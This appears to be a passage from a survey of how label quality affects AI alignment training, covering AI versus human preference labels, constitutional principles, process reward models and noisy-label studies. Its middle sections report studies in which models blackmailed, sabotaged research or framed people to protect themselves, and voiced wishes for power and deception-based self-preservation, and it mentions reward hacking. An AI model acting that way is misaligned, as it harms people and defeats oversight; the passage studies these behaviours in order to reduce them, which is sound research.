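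### The same pairs with different labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) came much closer to changing only the labels. Using existing answer pairs from OpenAI's summarization project and Anthropic's dialogue project, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels that Google's PaLM 2 Large gave to the same pairs. They then used each reward model to train a policy from the smallest PaLM 2 model with the same algorithm, and human evaluators judged the policies' answers.

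For the first two tasks below, the result is how often evaluators preferred the policy's answer to the starting model's. For the third, it is the share of answers evaluators judged harmless, and the starting model scored 64%. Reward model accuracy is how often the reward model's preferences matched human labels that the team held back from training.

| Task | Result, human labels | Result, AI labels | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels |
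|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 73% | 71% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which are statistical ties. These results are the main evidence that a model can replace human raters on ordinary tasks. Lee and colleagues estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

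Labels that often disagreed with human choices did surprisingly little damage. In one test, the labels came from a model as small as the policy. This model matched confident human choices on summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large model, yet evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time. The small model was also strongly biased by the order of the answers. In 56% of pairs it chose the same position, nearly always the second, even after the researchers swapped the answers. They asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which cancelled out much of this bias. Doing the same with human raters would double the cost, and the raters might remember their first choice.

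Better labels may still help. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how closely their AI labels matched human ones. The policy trained on the closer-matching labels did significantly better, though the researchers warn that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

The ties are limited evidence about quality because the people judging the policies were paid evaluators much like the raters who had supplied the human labels. If such people overlook a flaw, a policy can keep it without losing any comparisons. This can easily happen with length. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length cut their win rates from 71% and 73% to 59% and 61%. The researchers also noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the other sometimes wrote run-on sentences.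 A blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a test that small could easily miss one.

The human labels were also ordinary, and those for the dialogue tasks came from Anthropic's loosely managed raters. AI labels did as well as these or better, but that does not show how they would compare with labels from specialists with time to check facts. Lee and colleagues wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in areas such as medicine and law.

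The harmlessness result supports the claim that label quality limits these methods. Replacing human labels with AI labels on the same prompts and answer pairs raised the share of harmless answers from 76% to 88%. Another of the team's results supports the rival view that the training process is the limit. When the small model scored each new summary directly during training, without a separate reward model, the policy's win rate over the starting model rose from 68% to 74%. The same AI rater was more useful because its judgements no longer passed through a reward model that grew out of date.

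AI feedback has since spread well beyond these comparisons. Lambert traces rubric-based rewards back to it, and developers also use LLM judges to filter preference data.

### How much the text has to say

In *Constitutional AI*, using more of the 16 principles did not make the revised answers more harmless, although the wording of principles might be expected to matter a great deal when a model applies them. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) went further in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* and reduced the constitution to roughly one instruction, to do what is best for humanity.

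The researchers were looking for subtler problems than rude or dangerous answers. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, one model trained on human feedback for helpfulness suggested secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. The team chose five such traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and wrote four principles against each. A reward model trained with these principles was the best at giving low scores to statements expressing these traits. A reward model trained with the single general instruction did almost as well, and it was better at detecting ordinary harmful answers than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm.

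Crowdworkers rated the policy trained with the general instruction almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with a conventional constitution, and it expressed much less desire for power. The general instruction worked only with the largest models. Detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms, as Sparrow's rules had.

A short constitution leaves the model to decide what "best for humanity" means. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the model will take the meaning from its pretraining data, which may favour the perspectives most common there, and that developers may struggle to notice this before release. Kundu and colleagues also saw a significant drawback in leaving important moral questions to an opaque model. The human judgement that still shapes the labels comes from whatever people wrote online, and nobody has checked its quality.

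A developer can also choose principles by measurement. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to cut 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 and trained a model on the shorter list. Several of the 15 still overlap, such as "Humanity First" and "Less Humanity Threat".

Members of the public can also help write a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose statements about how an AI should behave and to vote on each other's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers turned the popular statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. The model did about as well in mathematics, language, helpfulness and harmlessness as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less social bias. People with no special training can evidently supply the content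 of a workable constitution, though researchers did the drafting. Voting favours majority views, so the text may include little of what outvoted groups believe.

In December 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the text of the company's safety policies to models that reason before they answer. A model given the policies in its prompt writes reasoning and answers, and another model grades them against the same policies. The model is then trained without the policies in the prompt, so it has to learn their content and recall it when a request requires it. People write the policies but none of the sample answers. This training does not remove every habit from pretraining. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in these models to the base model.

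Anthropic published a new, much longer constitution in January 2026. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) with many contributors, including several Claude models. It has over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, which makes it more than ten times as long as the published standing instructions for Claude Opus 4.5, as Willison noted in *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It keeps a few absolute bans, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly gives principles and reasons instead of rigid rules. Anthropic uses it to generate training material and to rank answers, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

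### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic then tested whether explaining good behaviour works better than only showing it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in the Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where the models worked on their own, they sometimes blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime to protect themselves or their goals. The researchers think this happened because nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools.

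They first tried to reduce the misbehaviour by training on cases like the test. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well, but misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting responses with the company's usual reward model worked even worse, apparently because that model was bad at evaluating such situations.

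They then had the model write new responses under an extra instruction to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, and deleted the instruction before training on the responses. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. Both sets used the same kind of scenario and showed the AI behaving well, but in the new set it explained its ethical reasons more often. The improvement must therefore have come from how the responses were written. Repeating some of the comparisons with 8,000 responses in every set gave similar results.

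Training on three million tokens of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, in which the AI itself faces the dilemma. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit, where training on test-like scenarios had helped little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, hardly ever resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

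Claude wrote the advice in several steps. In the last and most important step, it reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was aimed at the blackmail test. Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

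These results are strong evidence that the quality of training text can matter more than its quantity, but Claude produced the better text by applying a constitution that people had mostly written. Kutasov and colleagues did not train on a better or worse constitution, or on advice written by people, so they cannot say how much either would change the results. They also cannot fully explain why their methods work, and they tested the methods mainly on small and medium-sized models.

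Researchers at Anthropic also disagree about how widely these lessons apply. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found signs of this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. A model could then learn to give admirable reasons while acting on other considerations.

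No one has tested whether people would write better moral reasoning than Claude. In *Pay people to create high quality alignment training data*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 November 2026, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) proposed that AI companies find out by paying scholars and moral thinkers from many traditions to write out how they reason through hard cases and to play the assistant in long conversations. The writer argued that model-generated text is less varied than human thought and has a recognizable style, but reported no trial of the proposal.

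A trial in which scholars and Claude answer the same requests for advice under the same constitution could be affordable. If scholars write 500 finished words an hour and are paid $100 an hour, matching Claude's three million tokens of advice, or roughly 2.3 million words, would take about 4,500 hours and cost about $450,000. The post suggests two gigabytes of text or more, about 150 times as much, but the smaller set would be enough for a direct comparison.

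## 2022 to 2026: process supervision and the quality of step labels

Advice on moral dilemmas has no answer key, so any comparison between scholars and Claude would rest on somebody's opinion of the results. In mathematics, a program can check a final answer against an answer key at almost no cost, so paying people to mark the reasoning makes sense only if they catch mistakes that the check misses, or if their marks train a better model.

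### A right answer from a wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a reasoning error that checking only the final answer would miss. In the problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model had to find how many masks he uses every two days. It calculated that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12.

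Twelve is the right answer, so under outcome supervision the whole solution counts as correct, including the remark about days. Under process supervision, a rater approves the calculation of six masks a day and rejects the next step. A process reward model learns from these marks to score each step, whereas an outcome reward model learns only which solutions reached the right answer.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared process and outcome supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They tested 91 candidate raters on solutions where three researchers had agreed on the first major mistake, and admitted the 21 who marked at least three out of four correctly. A fifth of the training problems were marked independently by two raters each. They then dropped four raters who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time, which removed 21% of the data and left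 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

In the results below, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The models in the top two rows gave the most common answer (majority voting), and those in the bottom two used a reward model's scores to choose an answer. The last column gives the share of correct answers whose reasoning contained a wrong step.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
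|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated solutions written by people | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then an outcome reward model chose | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then a process reward model chose | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Human-written solutions made the reasoning much sounder but hardly improved the answers. The raters' step labels added little to either. The outcome reward model, which was trained on answer-based labels, had apparently learned to check steps without them. It agreed with the raters' step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

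The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is also too small to trust. Raters found flaws harder to judge when the answer was right, and the 3.5% would be 0.5% if both raters had to object, or 6.5% if one objection were enough.

### 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and about 80 times as many labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Raters marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but made no progress. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

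To join the main phase, each rater had to mark 30 test questions and match the researchers' gold labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers then hid 10 to 20 test problems in each later batch, and used the results to remove raters whose work had slipped and to write teaching material about common mistakes. Raters saw the correct final answer, which could clear up their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

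The researchers also chose which solutions raters would label. Labeling a solution with an obvious mistake improves a reward model little, so they picked solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The reward model must have missed at least one mistake in each of these. Raters stopped at the first wrong step, and the researchers retrained the reward model after every batch.

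The team tested the reward models with best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, calculated by multiplying the step scores. With up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, the process reward model picked a correct answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It did much better than the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with N. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

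The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team ran a fairer test on a smaller scale. It trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label, using the large process reward model in place of human raters. Labels on each step worked best at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, and labels based only on the final answer came last. Both kinds of whole-solution label gave the same amount of detail, but the large model could reject a right answer that came from bad reasoning. Extra detail and extra accuracy therefore both helped. The same set-up suggested that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label made each label worth about 2.6 ordinary ones.

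Lightman and colleagues attribute the weaker DeepMind result to scale. In their experiments too, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision. But they did not train a policy with their reward model, so their results apply to choosing among solutions, not to learning to write better ones.

### Labels without raters

Marking hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed labelling them automatically with Monte Carlo estimation, which judges a step by whether solutions continued from it reach the right answer. A model called the completer finishes the solution several times from that step, and a program checks each final answer. The "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The "hard" label is "correct" if at least one of them does.

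Suppose a completer writes eight endings from each of two steps in the face-mask solution. From the step about six masks a day, it might make one mistake and reach 12 seven times, for a soft label of 0.875. The next step, about two days in a day, already contains the 12, so the completer repeats it all eight times, for a soft label of 1.0. The nonsensical step gets a higher soft label than the sound one before it, and both get a hard label of "correct".

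On harder problems, the method also labels some good steps as wrong. If a step is sound but the completer can finish the problem from there only 10% of the time, all eight endings fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the step gets a hard label of "wrong". If a step is wrong but the completer corrects the mistake 10% of the time, the step has a 57% chance of being labelled "correct". Sampling 16 endings instead of eight cuts the chance of mislabelling the sound step to 19% but raises the chance of mislabelling the wrong one to 81%. More sampling reduces random error in the soft label, but not the systematic error from judging a step's correctness by how often the completer can finish the problem from it.

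Wang and colleagues saw a sign of this when they checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four endings per step and less accurate with more. The labels were still useful. Training Mistral 7B with step rewards raised its score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training it with an outcome reward model raised the score to 31.3%. Afterwards, the process reward model was worse than majority voting at choosing among the improved Mistral's answers, probably because it had learned from a weaker model's solutions.

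The team also reported that its labels trained a better reward model than PRM800K did. However, the team had four times as much data, and its test solutions came from open models whose work looked different from the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K. The team did not settle what effect the label errors had.

### A test for finding mistakes

Best-of-N selection rewards a model for picking right answers, however they were reached. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the wrong steps in 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to mathematical olympiads. Raters with doctoral-level expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one. Many hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem themselves, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three raters labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more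 labeled it until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions during labeling, mostly because no three raters agreed, so the test leaves out the solutions that raters disagreed about most.

According to the step labels, 3.5% of solutions with correct answers on GSM8K contained a wrong step, as did 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems of the four.

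ProcessBench scores a model by F1, the harmonic mean of how often it finds the first mistake in a flawed solution and how often it recognizes a flawless one. F1 is low unless both rates are high. A model that finds the first mistake in 30% of flawed solutions and recognizes 86% of flawless ones scores about 44, and one that approves every solution scores zero.

### Human labels against automatic ones

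Many of the same researchers, at Alibaba's Qwen team, then compared sources of step labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on human labels from PRM800K, labels from an LLM judge and Monte Carlo labels. They tested how well each version found mistakes on ProcessBench and how well it chose among eight solutions to a problem, averaged over seven mathematics and science benchmarks.

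| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Finding mistakes (F1) | Correct answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| No reward model, majority voting | – | – | 66.2% |

The model trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes, with less than a third as much data as the model trained on the judge's labels. Its advantage came from hard problems. On GSM8K it scored 68.2, below the 74.0 of the model trained on the team's Monte Carlo labels, but on Omni-MATH it scored 44.3 to the Monte Carlo model's 19.8. The Monte Carlo model recognized only 41% of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions, as one would expect if the completer used to produce its labels had often failed to finish hard problems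 from correct steps.

The order of the three main sources reversed when the reward models were tested on choosing the best of eight solutions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which gives credit only for a right final answer. A good process reward model marks down a solution with a wrong step even if its answer is right, and loses credit if it then picks a solution with a wrong answer, whereas a model that misses the wrong step keeps the credit. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the model trained on PRM800K found the mistake 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model trained on Math-Shepherd's data.

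Several public process reward models had also shifted towards judging answers, much like outcome reward models. In over 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, and the lowest score largely determines a solution's total score.

This account is plausible, but the reversal it explains is small. Reward models trained on human labels scored 1.0 point lower than those trained on Monte Carlo labels at choosing answers, but 16.4 points higher at finding mistakes. None of these reward models beat majority voting, so a developer who cared only about final answers would have gained nothing from them.

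The table also can't show how much of the human labels' lead came from the raters. The judge and the team's Monte Carlo method labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so the 6.4-point gap between them reflects the labels alone. PRM800K has different solutions, all to MATH problems, and Lightman and colleagues chose most of these solutions for their convincing mistakes. Such solutions may teach a model more about finding errors, whoever labels them. But the smaller dataset and narrower range of problems should have put the human labels at a disadvantage. To find out, someone would have to label PRM800K's solutions with both the judge and the Monte Carlo method, then train a model on each set of labels.

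### Cleaning the automatic labels

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the judge and the Monte Carlo method agreed on the location of the first mistake. This consensus filter removed about 60% of the data, but a model trained on the rest found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The two methods fail for different reasons, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right.

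The team then filtered a larger set of three million automatically labelled solutions down to 1.5 million. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on these scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. That was 17 points more than the same base model trained on PRM800K, the best public set of human labels, although the automatically labelled set had almost six times as many solutions. The model also outscored the judge that had helped to label its data, which scored 61.2. When used to choose among eight solutions, it beat majority voting by 1.4 points.

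Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, did better without any such training, scoring 87.9 when researchers asked it to check the solutions.

Other researchers have tried to clean Monte Carlo labels without a large judge. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that completers tend to mark correct steps as wrong on problems they seldom solve, and that strong completers tend to correct wrong steps on problems they usually solve. *SCAN* therefore kept problems that the completer often solved and adjusted each step's success rate for the completer's ability. If the completer succeeds 50% of the time from the start of a problem and 40% of the time from a given step, that step gets a label of 0.8.

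A model trained on 197,000 solutions labelled this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 for a model trained on PRM800K's human labels. It scored almost 13 points higher on GSM8K but about five points lower on OlympiadBench, so the human labels still gave better results on some of the harder problems.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that label errors themselves do damage. On PRM800K's test set, Monte Carlo labels matched human labels only 61% to 66.5% of the time, far below the 86% that Wang and colleagues had found on easier problems. Xie and colleagues used a small language model to find endings that reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being labelled, and counted them as failures. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%.

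Training on the corrected labels instead of the original ones, with the same solutions and base model, raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3 and accuracy at choosing among eight solutions from 71.5% to 74.7%. In a further round of training, the reward model's predictions replaced labels that strongly conflicted with them. This raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4 and selection accuracy to 75.9%, about the same as the 75.8% achieved by majority voting.

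A more radical approach uses no step labels. The method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) learns step scores from final answers, assuming that a solution is correct only if all its steps are. It remained effective when researchers replaced 5% to 20% of the correct solutions in its training data with flawed ones labeled "correct". On Omni-MATH, however, more than half of the solutions with right answers were flawed. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which also tries to reduce the need for step labels, concludes that they remain particularly important for locating mistakes.

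### Judges that reason before they mark

Part of the problem may be how reward models learn from labels. Most process reward models score a step immediately, whereas a human marker would work through it first. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge to write an analysis of each step before giving a verdict. Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge when its verdict matched a Monte Carlo label.

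With a 7-billion-parameter model, this judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while a conventional process reward model trained on the same kind of automatic label scored 39.7. The score rose 22 points without better labels, which supports the rival view that the training method can limit performance. In a related version of the experiment, the full method scored 60.5, and removing either the written analysis or the balancing of correct and incorrect examples lowered the score to 47.9.

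The labelling method still affected the judge's score, which rose from 53.8 to 61.9 when Xiong and colleagues labelled steps partly by whether they improved the chance of success, instead of only by whether success was still possible. The simpler rule gives the same label to a step that cuts the chance of success from 60% to 55% and a step that raises it from 10% to 50%.

### Rewarding only what a program can check

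In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to reason without step labels. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover the work, explains that the company trained an early version called R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards. A program compared final answers with the correct ones or ran code, and checked that the output followed the required format. Neither human raters nor a reward model scored the reasoning.

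The results so far suggest several reasons not to use process reward models in such training. Human step labels are expensive, and automatic ones are often wrong. It is also unclear what counts as a step. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting solutions at blank lines often separated an equation from the sentence introducing it, and that models trained to reason at length produced more than 150 fragments per solution. The team needed about two weeks on eight high-end processors to compute its own automatic labels.

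*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that using learned models to judge steps brings back reward hacking, which answer checking had removed. It proposes that programs check the steps as well as the answers, using rules derived from the type of output each operation should produce.

DeepSeek still used some human input. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For the full model, the company first collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. After the reasoning training, it added a stage with reward models trained on preferences, to make the model more helpful and harmless. People also have to supply correct answers to the problems, or tests for code, but each answer or test can be used to check any number of attempts.

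Verifiable rewards are strong evidence that better models don't always require better raters. DeepSeek did not need more step labels, or more careful ones, for tasks where a program could check the result. Uesato and colleagues had already found in 2022 that rewarding final answers gave nearly the same error rate as imitating full written solutions, with one to four tokens of human input per question instead of hundreds.

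An answer check still gives the face-mask solution full credit. Zheng and colleagues see the frequency of such solutions on hard problems as a basic limit of training on answers alone. Their figures come from 2024 models, and stronger models may make fewer of these mistakes. But for a student who wants to learn the method, a wrong explanation with a right answer may be worse than no explanation. Experts can also penalize bad reasoning without marking every step, by writing rubrics that take off points for it.

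A written proof has to be graded on its reasoning, so checking a final answer isn't enough. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels for proofs in ordinary language from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, instead of from human raters. This automates checking that previously needed a mathematician.

A correct step is harder to define outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching for documents, using step labels from a language model. The researchers marked 50 of the model's attempts themselves and agreed with 84% of those labels. When a second language model checked the labels, its agreement beyond chance (where 1 is perfect) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for steps of reasoning. The instructions were to judge whether a reasoning step added "new useful information", which the researchers concede is subjective.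 More careful raters might not apply that standard more consistently unless it is better defined.

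## 2022 to 2026: measuring wrong labels and what they cost

When two raters disagree about which of two chat replies is better, there is usually no answer key. Researchers must therefore choose what to treat as the correct label before they can count the wrong ones in a preference dataset, and the count depends heavily on that choice.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected error rates from earlier work and concluded that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training have the wrong label. Only one entry in their table covers human raters, whose error rate was 19% to 37% on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The rest cover labels from language models and reward models, and some of these treat human choices as the correct labels. The 22% error rate for AI labels on Reddit summaries,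 for example, is how often Google's labelling model disagreed with human choices in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, so any case where the human was wrong and the model right still counts as a model error.

Disagreement rates also overstate how often any one rater is wrong, since two raters who each mislabel 10% of pairs, independently of each other, disagree on 18% of them.

### Two audits of the same labels

Two teams audited the roughly 161,000 comparisons that Anthropic published from its 2022 assistant project, and they chose opposite gold labels.

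Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked the human labels against eight reward models that had done well on RewardBench. For each pair, they counted how many of the eight scored the rater's chosen answer higher.

| Reward models siding with the rater | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
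| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the reward models therefore contradicted the rater on about 26% of pairs. Reward models can be wrong too, so the team asked three people to label 160 of the pairs again, 40 from each row of the table. They could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad. The new labels matched the original rater's more often when more reward models agreed with the rater. In one pair where all eight disagreed with the rater, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The rater had preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys.

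When all eight reward models and the new labels contradicted the original choice, that choice was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. When the three people disagreed with each other, only 2% of cases came from mislabelling. They disagreed mostly because they set different thresholds for a good reply (37%), used different criteria (29%) or faced a question of taste (28%). Many harmlessness pairs contained two bad replies, such as two that gave harmful advice, so either label would have been arbitrary. More careful raters could have prevented the mistakes, but they would have needed a "both are bad" option to avoid the arbitrary labels.

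*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) treated the human labels as correct and tested a reward model against them. The model, which the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on Anthropic's comparisons and other data, scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. An earlier version that had not learned from Anthropic's data did so in 43%. The 26% nearly equals the figure from the other audit, but *SEAL* counts each disagreement as the reward model's error, not the rater's. Both audits measured how often raters and reward models disagreed, and neither figure shows which was right.

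For a third opinion, Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge whether each reply was helpful and harmless. It rated the two replies the same in 73% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, it agreed with the raters 86% of the time when both versions of the reward model also agreed with them, but only 34% of the time when both versions disagreed with them. Some of the reward model's apparent errors were therefore probably the raters' mistakes. The evidence is indirect, though, because two models trained on similar text may share the same bias.

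Yeh and colleagues also tested whether cleaner labels train a better policy. They reversed the 7% of labels that all eight reward models disagreed with, and dropped the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the rater, about 8% of the dataset. They then used DPO to train one Llama 3 8B policy on the original data and another on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared the two policies' replies to 100 prompts, and the policy trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time. With three other training algorithms, it won or tied 71% to 73% of the time.

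This changes little besides the labels, and it suggests that correcting or removing about 15% of a dataset can help noticeably. But the 77% includes an unstated number of ties. The cleaning may also have moved the labels towards AI models' preferences, which GPT-4o may share. A blind comparison by people would have been stronger evidence.

### Corrupting labels on purpose

Gao, Alon and Metzler avoided having to choose gold labels by simulating them with a reward model, which had 11 billion parameters and was trained on real preferences. They used a model with 770 million parameters to generate eight answers to each prompt, grouped the answers into four pairs, and labelled each pair using the reward model's scores. They then corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the smaller model on them with DPO. They used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers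 beat the starting model's.

The team ran this experiment on Reddit summaries and on helpfulness dialogues, with similar results. Below an error rate of 30%, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained policy still beat the starting model more than half the time, but at 50%, training made the model worse.

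Random flips would produce a curve like this. Making up for a flip rate of 30% takes about 6 times as many labels, and a rate of 45% takes 100 times as many. The team kept the number of labels fixed, so each further point of error did more damage than the last. On these results, a developer whose raters are wrong 20% of the time would gain only modestly from halving that rate, but reducing errors would help much more if the raters were close to guessing.

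The researchers corrupted labels by flipping them uniformly at random, by making mistakes more likely on close pairs, or by adding random noise to the scores behind the labels. At the same error rate, all three methods did similar harm.

Whether filtering helped did depend on the kind of error. Discarding every pair on which the reward model's confidence fell below 80% removed more than half the data, but it improved the policy when mistakes clustered on close pairs. It did not help when labels were flipped at a uniform rate, because those errors are just as common on clear pairs. A real developer could not filter this well, because the confidence scores came from the simulated truth. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model generally did not help with any kind of error.

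The exact numbers may not carry over to current models, which are far larger, or to datasets with several kinds of error at once. A more serious limit is that none of the three simulations included a systematic error. In every pair, the better answer was still more likely than the worse one to get the favourable label until the error rate reached 50%.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, offer a theoretical reason why training can tolerate so many random errors. In their simplified setting, a model's internal representations of prompts form two clusters, each with its own correct response. If the clusters are far enough apart, the policy ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even when the flip rate is close to half. The gap between the tolerable flip rate and half shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of pairs,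 so it is almost eight times smaller with 100,000 pairs than with 1,000. When the clusters overlap, the policy needs many more pairs. Many of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, where GPT-4 Turbo often detected no difference between the replies, probably resemble the overlapping case.

### When correct labels are not enough

A policy can also get worse when every label is right. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs, always favouring the answer it scored higher, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these. They then optimized policies against the smaller models by best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This is overoptimization,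 which Stiennon and colleagues had seen with human judges in 2020.

The team found formulas that describe the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy moves away from where it started. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-N peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt. By d = 5, the gain is gone. Halving β would double both the peak gold score and the value of d at which it occurs.

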